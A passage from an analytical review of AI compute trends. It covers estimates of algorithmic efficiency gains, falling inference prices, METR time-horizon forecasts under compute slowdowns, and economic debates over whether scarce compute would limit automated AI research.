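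Ho points out that GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 have fairly similar architectures but came out almost six years apart, so tenfold annual progress would imply a millionfold gain in efficiency between them. He suspects that better data accounts for most of that gain, as developers moved from raw web pages to filtered text and synthetic examples aimed at the tasks they cared about. He admits that this may not fully explain the numbers, since studies that try to exclude distilled models still find fast progress.

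Post-training also raises the estimates based on benchmarks. The 2024 study covered only pre-training, but Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the shift to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, was worth about as much as ten times more pre-training compute. Part of that gain comes from shifting costs from training to use. In Scher's comparison of two models from the Chinese company Alibaba, Qwen3-30B-A3B outperformed Qwen2.5-72B 7.5 months later with about a tenth of the training compute, equivalent to a roughly 40-fold reduction per year. Yet it cost more to run, because its price per token was similar and it used many more tokens for each answer.

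Finally, benchmark scores can exaggerate progress. Developers sometimes train models to do well on well-known tests. Scher's index also includes tasks that require a model to use software tools, which hardly anyone trained models to do in 2023. Older models therefore look especially weak on it, which makes newer models look more efficient by comparison.

| Estimate | Annual fall in compute needed | Performance held fixed | Models compared |
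|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | about 3-fold | Text prediction, before post-training | 231 models, 2012–2023 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | about 2.1-fold | Text prediction, before post-training | Small models, extrapolated to 2023 budgets |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | about 6-fold | Combined score on 38 benchmarks | Most capable models of each date, excluding distilled ones |
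| Scher | 16-fold (median) to 60-fold (average) | Average score on ten benchmarks | Models that reached each score with the least compute, 2023–2025 |

Ho's best guess, counting all training compute, is tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50, though he says it might change from day to day. The lowest and highest rates in the table can both be right because they measure different things. The 3-fold rate describes how much pre-training improved over a decade, and the much higher rates describe how quickly followers have recently matched the scores of earlier models.

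### How a fixed threshold loses its meaning

Suppose that a capability takes 10²⁵ FLOP to produce today. If the requirement falls by a factor r each year, the time until 10²⁴ FLOP is enough is

years = ln 10 ÷ ln r

At 3 times a year this is about 2.1 years, at 6 times about 15 months, and at 60 times about 7 months.

A rule that covers every model trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP would almost at once stop covering new models with the abilities that take exactly 10²⁵ FLOP today, because any algorithmic improvement would let developers train them with less. Once better algorithms had cut the compute needed by a factor of ten, a developer could match those abilities with 10²⁴ FLOP. Unless lawmakers lowered the threshold, the rule would then also miss a model trained with just under 10²⁵ FLOP, which would be as capable as one that takes almost 10²⁶ FLOP today.

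As the compute requirement falls, more developers can also afford the capability. With the chips and rental prices used earlier for the Llama example, 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 7 million chip-hours and costs $10 million to $20 million. A tenfold reduction brings the cost to $1 million to $2 million, and a second brings it to $100,000 to $200,000. That second reduction would come after about four years at the lowest rate and a little over a year at the highest, even if chips became no cheaper.

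Catch-up rates are more relevant to a rule aimed at dangerous capabilities, because someone seeking a harmful capability benefits from lower compute needs whether they come from a new algorithm, better data or another company's model. But extending a 60-fold rate over many years would be a mistake, because it comes from a short period when developers adopted reasoning, which they can do only once, and made heavy use of stronger models' outputs.

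### Cheaper imitation and a higher frontier

The same algorithmic improvement that lets developers with little compute reproduce existing capabilities also lets those with the most compute reach capabilities that no model has had before.

As algorithms improve, reproducing a dangerous capability takes less compute, which makes the capability harder to contain after one company has produced it. Ho gives the example of models good enough to help novices develop biological weapons. If efficiency improves quickly and others can copy the methods, the novices might soon have enough compute to train such a model themselves. The first company's safeguards would then protect the public only until others trained similar models.

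At the frontier, developers use the savings to train better models. Ho, Denain and colleagues estimate that better methods would raise capability by about 0.3 units a year if training compute stayed constant, roughly half the distance between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. With the effect of more compute included, the rise was 0.55 units. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows tenfold a year, a figure they round down after multiplying annual growth of 1.5-fold from better hardware, 2.5-fold from investment and 3-fold from algorithms. Using the sixfold estimate for algorithms would double their figure.

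The two effects can proceed at different speeds. Distillation reduces the compute needed to reproduce existing capabilities, but it does little to extend the frontier because it requires a stronger model to learn from. New architectures may instead help large developers most. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that algorithmic gains over roughly a decade were 3,360-fold at 2023 compute budgets but only about 20-fold at 10¹⁶ FLOP, less than the 32-fold gain they attribute to hardware over ten years. If gains depend on scale in this way, scarce compute could also slow the discovery of better algorithms.

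### The falling cost of running models

The price of using models has also fallen fast, and reproducing a capability matters less when anyone can rent it cheaply. In 2025, Epoch AI's *AI inference price trends* compared the prices of models that reached the same scores on six benchmarks. The price per token fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and score. The price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023, and by December 2024 a much smaller model, Phi 4, scored higher for 12 cents. The fastest falls were the most recent, so Epoch AI was less sure that they would last.

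Price per token can mislead because newer models often write far more tokens for each answer. Estimates of the yearly decline are lower when they use the full cost of reaching a given score. Genewein and colleagues cite one estimate of 5-fold to 10-fold a year and another, from 2026, that averages 13-fold across reasoning, mathematics and science. The second matches the figure Epoch AI published in September 2026.

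Algorithms account for only part of this, because providers also compete on price, serve more customers per chip and buy better hardware. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) draws on research that tried to isolate the contribution of algorithms. That research looked at openly available models, where competition leaves less room for profit margins, and removed hardware gains of about 1.3-fold a year. This left a gain of about 3.2-fold a year on the science questions, which is close to the 2024 estimate for pre-training but comes from a small number of models over a year and a half.

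Even the slower rates compound quickly. Genewein and colleagues calculate that if better hardware and algorithms cut the cost of a fixed task fourfold a year, a task that takes $1 billion of compute today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* accepts that reasoning models can still need a great deal of compute for newly solvable tasks, but argues that this burden may not last because the cost of any given capability falls so fast.

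For some misuse, the cost is already too low to be much of a barrier. Scher cites a study in which language models developed working cyberattacks for about $24 each, and argues that whether a model can do a harmful task at all matters more than how many tokens it uses. A commenter replied that cost still matters for the hardest tasks models can do. Both points can be true of the same capability at different times. When a model first makes an attack possible, only a well-funded group may be able to afford it, but after a few years of falling prices, almost anyone may be able to.

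## What slower compute growth would do to forecasts of AI capability

Slower compute growth leaves a developer with less compute for its final training runs. It also slows the discovery of better algorithms, because researchers need compute to test them. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) combines both effects to estimate how long a slowdown would delay AI agents that can complete long tasks. The estimated delays range from about two to seven years, depending on the task's length and how reliably the agent has to complete it.

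### METR's time horizon

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures a model by the length of the tasks it can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time humans typically take for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR times skilled professionals on tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, then runs the model on the same tasks. It fits an S-shaped curve relating the model's chance of success to the human time, and finds the human time at which that chance is 50%. The 80% horizon comes from the same curve and is shorter, because models are more reliable on shorter tasks.

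The time horizon measures task difficulty rather than the model's working time, which is usually several times shorter than a person's. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take human professionals between 90 minutes and 3 hours, the agent always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The professionals started without any background on the tasks, so two hours of their work is closer to two hours from a new hire than from someone who knows the project.

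From 2019 to 2025, the longest time horizon of any model doubled about every 7 months. METR found that an exponential curve fitted the data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. But a curve that depends only on the date cannot be used to predict what would happen if developers' budgets grew more slowly.

### From compute growth to time-horizon growth

Whitfill and colleagues start from effective compute, the product of algorithmic efficiency (A) and training compute (C). They assume that some smooth function F converts it into a time horizon:

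time horizon = F(A × C)

For algorithmic efficiency, they use a standard equation from the economics of innovation, in which E is experiment compute:

yearly change in A ∝ A^(1 − β) × E^λ

The exponent λ determines how much extra experiments help, and β determines how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Dividing both sides by A shows that the percentage growth of A is proportional to E^λ ÷ A^β, so more experiment compute (E) speeds up progress, but each improvement in A makes the next one harder. The two effects balance when A grows at λ/β times the rate of E. Compute has been growing so fast that A would close half of any gap from this balance within months, so Whitfill and colleagues ignore the adjustment period.

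All growth rates here are logarithmic, which means that fourfold growth a year is twice as fast as twofold growth. The equation for the time horizon then becomes

growth of time horizon = γ × (growth of C + growth of A)

where γ is the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when effective compute rises by 1%. If a developer always divides its research compute between training and experiments in the same proportions, C and E both grow at the rate of the total. Replacing the growth of A with λ/β times that rate gives the main result:

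growth of time horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of research compute

The ratio between the two growth rates is fixed only if γ is constant. Whitfill and colleagues infer from the historical record that it is. Compute and time horizons both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, and in their model this could not have happened if the return to compute had been rising or falling. A constant γ makes F a power law, so multiplying effective compute by ten always multiplies the horizon by the same factor.

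They estimate γ at about 0.454 and cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI. With these values, doubling training compute alone lengthens the horizon by about 37%. If experiment compute also doubles, the gain rises to about 85% once the resulting better methods are available.

Suppose compute growth slows from fourfold to twofold a year. Compute would then take twice as long to double, and so would the time horizon, whose doubling time would rise from 7 months to 14. Increasing the horizon from 5 hours to 160 hours, roughly a working month, requires five doublings, which would take 35 months at the old pace and 70 months at the new one.

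The steady trends alone cannot show that compute drove the increase in the time horizon, because research staff and investment were growing too. That claim therefore depends on the equations being right.

### A test on two model families

If F is a power law, models built with the same algorithms but different amounts of compute should fall on a straight line when time horizon is plotted against compute on logarithmic scales. Models built with other algorithms should fall on a line with the same slope. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on two model families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The models within each family differ in size but share nearly the same training methods. They inferred most of the time horizons from scores on other benchmarks. They also ran the Llama models on METR's own tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does.

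They fitted one slope to all 30 data points but let each combination of family and benchmark have its own starting level. Compute explained 90.6% of the variation that remained after allowing for those levels (R² = 0.906), but the largest models did somewhat worse than the line predicted.

Part of the reason may be that Meta trained every size of Llama on the same text, so the 8-billion-parameter model saw nearly 2,000 tokens per parameter and the 405-billion-parameter model only about 39. Training the small model on so much text used more compute than necessary to reach its prediction error. When Whitfill and colleagues replaced each model's actual compute with the least that could have achieved its prediction error, the R-squared rose to 0.949.

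The remaining bend matters because developers will be working at the top end. The fit covers about four orders of magnitude of compute, but it comes from only two families, and Whitfill and colleagues do not consider it decisive. The test also doesn't show how experiment compute produces better algorithms, because it deliberately holds algorithms fixed.

Their estimate of γ also gives a rate of algorithmic progress. They work out how fast effective compute must have grown to produce the observed time horizons, then subtract the growth in training compute. The result is about 3.5-fold a year, close to the 3-fold estimate from text prediction, even though the new figure includes post-training. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 2-fold to 37-fold, so the result hardly narrows the range of earlier estimates.

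### The delay under OpenAI's spending plans

Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on data from OpenAI, which had the most data on both compute and time horizons. They reconstructed its spending on research compute from 2018 to 2025 using tax filings and Epoch AI's estimates, then converted dollars into FLOP. For the years to 2030, they used OpenAI's 2025 projection of its compute spending and assumed that chips would keep getting cheaper at the past rate. In this projection, compute grows at about its historical pace until roughly 2028 and then slows. They assumed that after 2030 it would keep growing at the 2029 to 2030 rate.

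With this slower compute growth, AI would complete month-long tasks at 50% reliability in 2033, compared with 2029 if the old trend continued. Relative to that trend, week-long tasks at 50% reliability would be delayed by about 2 years, and month-long tasks at 80% reliability by 7 years.

A slowdown causes a longer delay for goals that require higher reliability, because the 80% horizon is shorter than the 50% horizon on any given date and more of its growth has to happen after the slowdown. Suppose that when compute growth halves, a model is two doublings short of a goal at 50% reliability and four short at 80%. If the doubling time rises from 7 to 14 months, the wait grows from 14 to 28 months at 50% reliability and from 28 to 56 months at 80%, so the delays are 14 and 28 months. Delays are also longer for longer tasks, for the same reason. A slowdown would therefore give a safety team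 little extra time to prepare for agents that sometimes complete week-long projects, but much more to prepare for agents that can reliably work for months.

If the bend at the top of the Llama and Qwen data is real, the delays get longer. Whitfill and colleagues repeated the forecast assuming that returns to compute decline as models grow. This version fitted the two families only slightly better, with an R-squared of 0.972, but it lengthened the delay for week-long tasks from 2 years to 7. The forecast therefore depends heavily on the shape of the curve, even though both shapes fit the data almost equally well.

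Developers could postpone the effect of slower compute growth by shifting compute from experiments to training. Final training runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute spending in 2024, which leaves plenty to shift. For a while, the time horizon would grow faster than expected from total research compute, but developers would run fewer of the experiments that lead to better algorithms later.

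### If researchers are also a limit

The most consequential assumption is that algorithmic progress depends only on experiment compute. Some forecasters expect a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve algorithms, the better algorithms produce better AI researchers, and progress accelerates without more chips. The model excludes this possibility because its equations have no term for research labour, so adding AI researchers would not speed up progress without more compute for experiments. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge this and say that their model holds only until such a feedback loop begins, if it ever does.

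Whitfill and colleagues also tried adding labour, giving it about two-thirds of the weight in producing new algorithms and experiment compute one-third. OpenAI's staff had been growing 1.6-fold a year. If that continued while compute growth halved, time-horizon growth would fall by about 45% instead of 50%. They add that staff and compute would probably slow together, since the same investors pay for both, which would bring the result back towards 50%.

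The small difference is reassuring only about human researchers, because the number of automated ones could grow much faster than 1.6-fold a year. By the same formula, if compute growth fell from fourfold to twofold a year, research labour would have to grow almost sevenfold a year to compensate. No company could hire people at that rate for long, but AI agents might supply that much labour if they could do researchers' work. The calculation also assumes that labour can substitute for scarce compute fairly easily, which researchers dispute.

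There is some evidence that AI has started to speed up research. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR found this acceleration in an index of Anthropic's benchmark scores and thought AI had probably caused much of it, though METR had no decisive evidence. Outsiders cannot fully check METR's reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

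AI systems were still weak at some parts of research in November 2026. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). If people still have to choose which experiments to run, automated labour will grow more slowly than the number of agents.

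### Spending and time horizons in 2026

OpenAI has raised its spending plans since the forecast. Stan (2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*) reports that the company gave investors a figure of $600 billion in February 2026 and, five months later, $856 billion for compute through 2030. Growth could still slow despite the larger total, because the forecast depends on how fast spending grows from year to year. If OpenAI spent 43% more in every year than it had planned, its spending would grow at the same rate as before. The time horizon would be about 37% longer on any given date, or roughly 3 months of progress at the old pace.

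The plan also depends on outside money. The July presentation projected that OpenAI would burn $278 billion in cash through 2030. The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) reports that spending accelerated sharply in the second half of 2026. The 2025 projection has compute growth slowing only from about 2028, so this acceleration is consistent with it but does not test the slowdown.

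However, time horizons have recently grown much faster than the 7-month trend. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which expanded the test from 170 tasks to 228, again found a doubling time of 196 days from 2019 to 2025, but 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. Less than two months later, she reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that METR already estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, and she called her prediction much too conservative.

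Compute growth did not speed up to match. A 131-day doubling time is almost sevenfold growth a year. With the values of γ and λ/β above, research compute would have had to grow about ninefold a year to produce it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute spending rose from about $6 billion a year in mid-2024 to $13 billion in mid-2025. Even with better chips, that probably bought only three to four times as many operations. Something other than the quantity of compute must have contributed to the faster growth.

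One possible cause of the recent acceleration is training on problems with checkable answers, which suits the kind of task in METR's test. Epoch AI found that the acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where such training works best. Developers may not be able to repeat a gain of that size. If they can't, time-horizon growth could fall back towards its old relationship with compute.

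Another explanation is that some doublings are easier than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes. Models could therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one with much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours would take. GPT-4's horizon was under 4 minutes, so its successors passed through this easy stretch. But growth stayed fast beyond it, with the horizon rising from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 that November, a doubling every 3.7 months.

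The faster start makes the forecast for month-long tasks look too late. From a time horizon of 12 hours in February 2026, a working month is less than four doublings away. Even at the old pace of 7 months per doubling, AI would reach it in the spring of 2028, about when OpenAI's projected slowdown begins. Most of the four-year delay would then apply to harder tasks instead. A working year takes 3.6 more doublings after a working month, or a little over two years at the old pace and more than four if growth halves.

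These dates are rough because METR's test has very few tasks long enough for the newest models. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and in May 2026 METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's results in November. Newsroom America reports that the new test includes much longer tasks and still shows exponential growth. Measured horizons also depend on how much text METR lets a model process and produce.

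The growth rate is less uncertain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the human completion times and found that doubling times changed by less than 10%. But a systematic error as large as the differences between individual testers would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, equivalent to about 8 months of progress at the old pace, or 17 months if the growth rate halves.

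The gap between METR's tasks and everyday work could matter much more. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared 80% horizons extrapolated from METR's results with data on work inside OpenAI and Google. For the same models, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The comparison is indirect because Naam inferred the METR horizons from a separate capability index. The companies' data may also include tasks that nobody could have completed. But if the true gap is close to 33-fold, horizons on everyday work are about five doublings behind those on METR's tasks, and would take about 3 years to catch up at the old pace, or 6 if compute growth halved.

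## Whether scarce compute would hold back automated AI research

Whitfill and colleagues forecast a compute slowdown, but their forecast would no longer hold after a software-only singularity (also called a software intelligence explosion), in which automated researchers keep speeding up progress without new hardware. Even automated researchers would need chips to test their ideas, though. With a fixed stock of chips, a huge automated workforce might spend most of its time waiting for experiments to finish.

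Whether scarce compute would hold back automated AI research affects how much warning regulators would get. If progress depends on experiments, it can't outpace the supply of chips for long, and new chips are hard to hide because a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build. If research labour can replace experiments, capabilities could jump inside existing data centres, with no purchase or construction for anyone to notice. In that case, according to Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), AI could go from human level to far beyond it in a few months or years.

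### Elasticity and the speed limit

Both sides of the dispute use a production function, an equation for how much a firm gets out of its inputs. Theirs has a constant elasticity of substitution:

pace of progress = (½ × compute^ρ + ½ × labour^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Labour means research thinking, whether people or machines do it. All three quantities are measured relative to today, so each starts at 1, and the halves give the two inputs equal weight. The exponent ρ determines how well one input can substitute for the other. The elasticity of substitution is 1 ÷ (1 − ρ), and it measures how much a firm changes its mix of inputs when their relative price changes. If the elasticity is 2 and wages rise 1% relative to the price of compute, the firm uses 2% more compute per worker. When the elasticity is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and plenty of one makes up for a shortage of the other. When it is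 below 1, ρ is negative and the inputs are complements, so the scarce input limits output.

Suppose ρ is −0.2 and compute stays at 1. As labour grows, labour to the power −0.2 shrinks towards zero, leaving only the compute term, ½. Raising ½ to the power 1/ρ, or −5, gives 32, so an unlimited supply of perfect researchers would speed up progress at most 32-fold.

| Research labour | Pace if ρ = −0.4 | Pace if ρ = −0.2 | Pace if ρ = 0 |
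|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times today's | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 times | 4.9 | 10 | 32 |
| 100,000 times | 5.5 | 20 | 316 |
| Unlimited | 5.7 | 32 | No limit |

A speed limit slows progress more than the table suggests, because ideas also get harder to find. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) combines the production function with the standard innovation equation, in which β is how quickly new ideas become harder to find and λ is how much extra research effort helps. If compute and labour are complements, research effort reaches a ceiling while ideas keep getting harder to find, so progress speeds up for a while and then slows. An intelligence explosion would then require β to be negative, meaning that each discovery makes the next one easier. In that case, human researchers alone could set one off, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.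 If compute and labour are substitutes, an explosion only requires λ to be larger than β. They think that is possible, though the evidence is mixed.

### Two answers from the same data

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers at AI companies. They used 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, covering headcount, wages, the rental price of chips and the compute behind each company's models. Compute became far cheaper relative to researchers over that decade. If the two are good substitutes, companies should have responded by using much more compute per employee. They did, and the estimated elasticity is 2.58.

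Whitfill and Wu's second estimate assumes that a useful experiment has to be close in size to the company's largest models. Training runs grew so fast that an experiment of that size became more expensive even as each operation became cheaper. They therefore measured research compute by how many frontier-sized experiments it could run. The price of such an experiment rose faster than wages, yet companies spent a growing share of their money on experiments, as they would if researchers couldn't do without them. The resulting elasticity was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers add nothing unless they get extra experiments.

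Companies don't publish their research compute, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that every company's research compute was a third of its training compute in every year, a ratio The Information had reported for OpenAI in 2024. That figure may well be wrong, since Epoch AI later estimated that final training runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute spending that year. The error would not distort the estimates if the true ratio had stayed constant. If it changed, both estimates could be wrong, and the second one badly, because it treats the number of frontier-sized experiments as fixed for a decade.

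The first estimate uses better data, but it assumes that raw compute is the right measure. If that were true, adding the size of training runs to the analysis should not have changed the elasticity, yet it fell from 2.58 to about zero. The data are therefore evidence against the raw-compute version, though they give little support to the alternative.

### Epoch AI's case for a bottleneck and Davidson's replies

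Epoch AI had no good estimate for AI research, so it used evidence from the rest of the economy. In a post that Forethought quotes, it argues that if research labour and experiments are complements, software can drive an acceleration only until compute runs short. Complementary inputs are common in other industries. One study puts the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American manufacturing at 0.7, or a ρ of about −0.4. Epoch AI thinks a value this low would end a software-only acceleration before efficiency had improved tenfold.

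Another, more intuitive argument for a compute bottleneck is that machine learning is an empirical field, so researchers have to run experiments to learn which ideas work. Automated researchers could make experiments less wasteful, but eventually there would be no waste left to remove. After that, each discovery would take more experiments than the last because the easier discoveries would already have been made, so a fixed stock of chips would produce discoveries more and more slowly.

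Tom Davidson, who wrote the Forethought piece, thinks that compute and labour are probably complements but that studies of manufacturing overstate the bottleneck. The ratio of labour to capital typically varies only about twofold in these studies, while automation could multiply research labour many thousands of times. The studies also measure the effect of having more workers, whereas automated researchers would become smarter and faster as well. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if all their colleagues were as good as the company's best instead of its median.

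Firms can also invent ways of working that suit whichever input has become abundant, which may be why economies behave over the long run as if ρ were close to 0. This can take years or decades in the ordinary economy, but Davidson thinks fast automated researchers might do so in days or weeks. They could also choose the route to better AI that needs the fewest experiments, such as improving the software around a model instead of the model itself.

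Davidson also replies that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, so a company can run more experiments on the same chips. A sceptic can answer that only experiments near frontier size count, and that a fixed stock of chips allows only a fixed number of those. But the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run fell over the past decade. Davidson argues that algorithmic progress would have slowed if these experiments had been the bottleneck.

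This is good evidence against an elasticity near zero. It is weaker evidence about a future with fixed chips, because growing scale may have produced some of the progress. Gundlach and colleagues found that the advantage of transformers over older designs grows with compute, so part of a decade's apparent progress came from using transformers at increasing scale.

Davidson also finds the implied speed limits hard to believe. At a ρ of −0.4, trillions of superintelligent researchers would make progress less than six times as fast, even though they could design far better experiments, run them at smaller scale, and stop unpromising ones early. He considers a limit below 10× implausible and one below 30× doubtful, so he puts ρ between −0.2 and 0. These judgements come from his own reasoning and conversations with AI researchers, and he concedes that a sceptic could accept a low limit.

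Within that range, Davidson expects compute to make little difference until research labour has grown about 100,000-fold. But in the table, when research labour has grown a thousandfold, the pace is already three times slower with a ρ of −0.2 than with a ρ of 0. Davidson tentatively estimates a 10% to 40% chance that effective training compute will at some point grow 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware.

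### The compute behind past discoveries

Past discoveries provide some evidence of how much compute research needs. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 improvements to pre-training that Meta and DeepSeek used in Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and their predecessors. For each improvement, Barnett added up the operations used to train every model in the paper that introduced it, and recorded the combined speed of the chips.

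Many of the totals are tiny by today's standards. The experiments in the original transformer paper took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on one machine with eight chips. A single A100 at top speed could repeat them in about 36 hours. Nine of the 36 innovations took almost no operations, often because they were faster ways of computing the same result and could be checked with a short trial. Some of these still required a lot of hardware. Researchers developed ZeRO, a method for spreading training over many chips, on a cluster about as fast as 50 H100s.

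Barnett then calculated that about half of the innovations would still have been possible if each project had been limited to the number of operations used to train GPT-2, or to eight H100s. He concludes that compute caps are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically unless they are very tight or governments combine them with other measures. This matters for proposals to cap research compute, such as California's SB 27.

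These figures understate how much compute the discoveries took, because papers rarely report failed attempts and often leave full-scale tests to later work. The catalogue also excludes post-training and anything that companies keep secret. On the other hand, researchers with fewer chips would probably have used them more carefully.

Half of the innovations could also account for much more or less than half of the progress. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the switch to transformers produced most of the efficiency gain up to 2023, and the experiments in the transformer paper would have fit easily under the GPT-2 cap. However, most of that gain appears only in large training runs, so a discovery can take little compute to make but a great deal to produce most of its benefit.

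The compute used to develop new methods has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, excluding innovations that needed almost no compute. That is faster than chips have become cheaper but slower than the roughly fourfold annual growth of the largest training runs. Researchers have therefore been testing ideas at a shrinking fraction of frontier size, and Davidson's argument depends on their being able to do so. If the trend continues, developing a typical innovation in 2028 will take about 10²⁴ FLOP and the equivalent of 1,000 H100s, and Barnett thinks caps at those levels might slow progress.

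### Two economic models from 2026

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, avoid choosing a production function, because they think nobody understands well enough how AI capabilities translate into research. They ask instead how much each improvement in AI has to help researchers for progress to accelerate on its own. Their condition is

return to research × gain in research effort per unit of capability × gain in capability from better algorithms > 1

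They put the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and the inputs to research have each grown about threefold a year. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, and put the last term at 6.5. The middle term then has to exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, so each point on the index has to raise research effort by more than about 15%.

The actual gain has probably been smaller. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff have since reported a fourfold gain in their productivity. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, and Cunningham and colleagues think even that is too high. But they think the gain per point is rising, so progress could still become self-sustaining in the near future.

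In this model, a shortage of compute for experiments would make each new generation of AI less useful to researchers than the one before. Cunningham and colleagues list this among the best arguments against an acceleration, but they have no reliable estimate of how large the effect would be. They also consider a shortage of training compute. If new algorithms improve results only in larger training runs, even much better algorithms would help little until the developer had enough chips for those runs.

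Tadepalli's model leaves out both shortages. It counts only the chips that run automated researchers as compute, and it treats experiments as free. For an explosion to occur, AI must take over research tasks quickly enough and become cheaper quickly enough at the tasks it can already do. Both conditions held in 49% of his simulations, and the cost of running AI was usually the tighter constraint. He warns against reading the 49% as a probability. At most, the result shows whether AI labour could sustain an explosion if experiments were never scarce. The model also leaves out the possibility that AI becomes better than the best people at choosing experiments, which could make an explosion more likely.

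### Getting more from each experiment

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures how well AI systems choose experiments. It tests 20 models on eight open-ended problems in AI research, on topics such as selecting training data and fine-tuning. The model being tested designs experiments and interprets the results, while a second AI agent, the same in every run, writes and runs the code. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours on one H100. At least two human experts tried each problem under the same limits, and models are compared with the best human attempt. A model that matches that expert's result with half the chip time has a compute multiplier of 2.

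Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The best models' multipliers doubled about every 14 months until December 2025, and have doubled every 3 months since. In the production function, a higher multiplier has the same effect as more chips. With a ρ of −0.2, researchers who got 2.3 times as much out of every experiment would raise the speed limit from 32 to about 74, and each further doubling of the multiplier would double the limit.

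Models have improved much more at matching an expert's result quickly than at surpassing it. The quality of their final results has doubled about every 15 months, with no sign of acceleration. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI system classify 540 of the models' final submissions, and it found none with a component new to the research literature. It found none among the experts' submissions either, so 40 hours on one chip may give little opportunity to invent something new.

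Frontier research is also messier than these tasks. Developers run many experiments at once on thousands of chips and often have no quick, reliable way to score whether an idea worked. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, the multipliers of the two models they tested fell by about half, although four tasks are too few for a firm conclusion. Unlike the best human researchers, models also rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a small improvement was noise.

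Another of their tests comes closer to measuring substitution. They made Claude Opus 5.0 keep thinking while its experiments ran, instead of waiting for results. It became 1.38 times as efficient with experiment compute, at a 53% higher total cost. The 95% interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the true effect could be zero, but Davidson's argument depends on this kind of trade.

A researcher who could predict the result of an experiment wouldn't have to run it. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 past experiments. The models have closed about half the gap between a naive guess and the best possible prediction, and on the current trend they would close 90% of it by late 2030. Their predictions are improving much more slowly than the compute multiplier has grown recently, so models can't yet skip most experiments.

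Adding the multiplier trend to Cunningham and colleagues' model makes self-sustaining progress more likely, because better AI then also gets more out of experiment compute. If AI directs all experiments and no research money goes to people, the condition for self-sustaining progress holds across most of the plausible range of values. If a third of the money goes to human researchers, the condition fails across the whole range once experiments take more than about 30% of spending. Jaffe and Sherburn call these calculations naive extrapolations because the calculations assume that results from one H100 carry over to frontier research.

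### The AI Futures Project's forecasts

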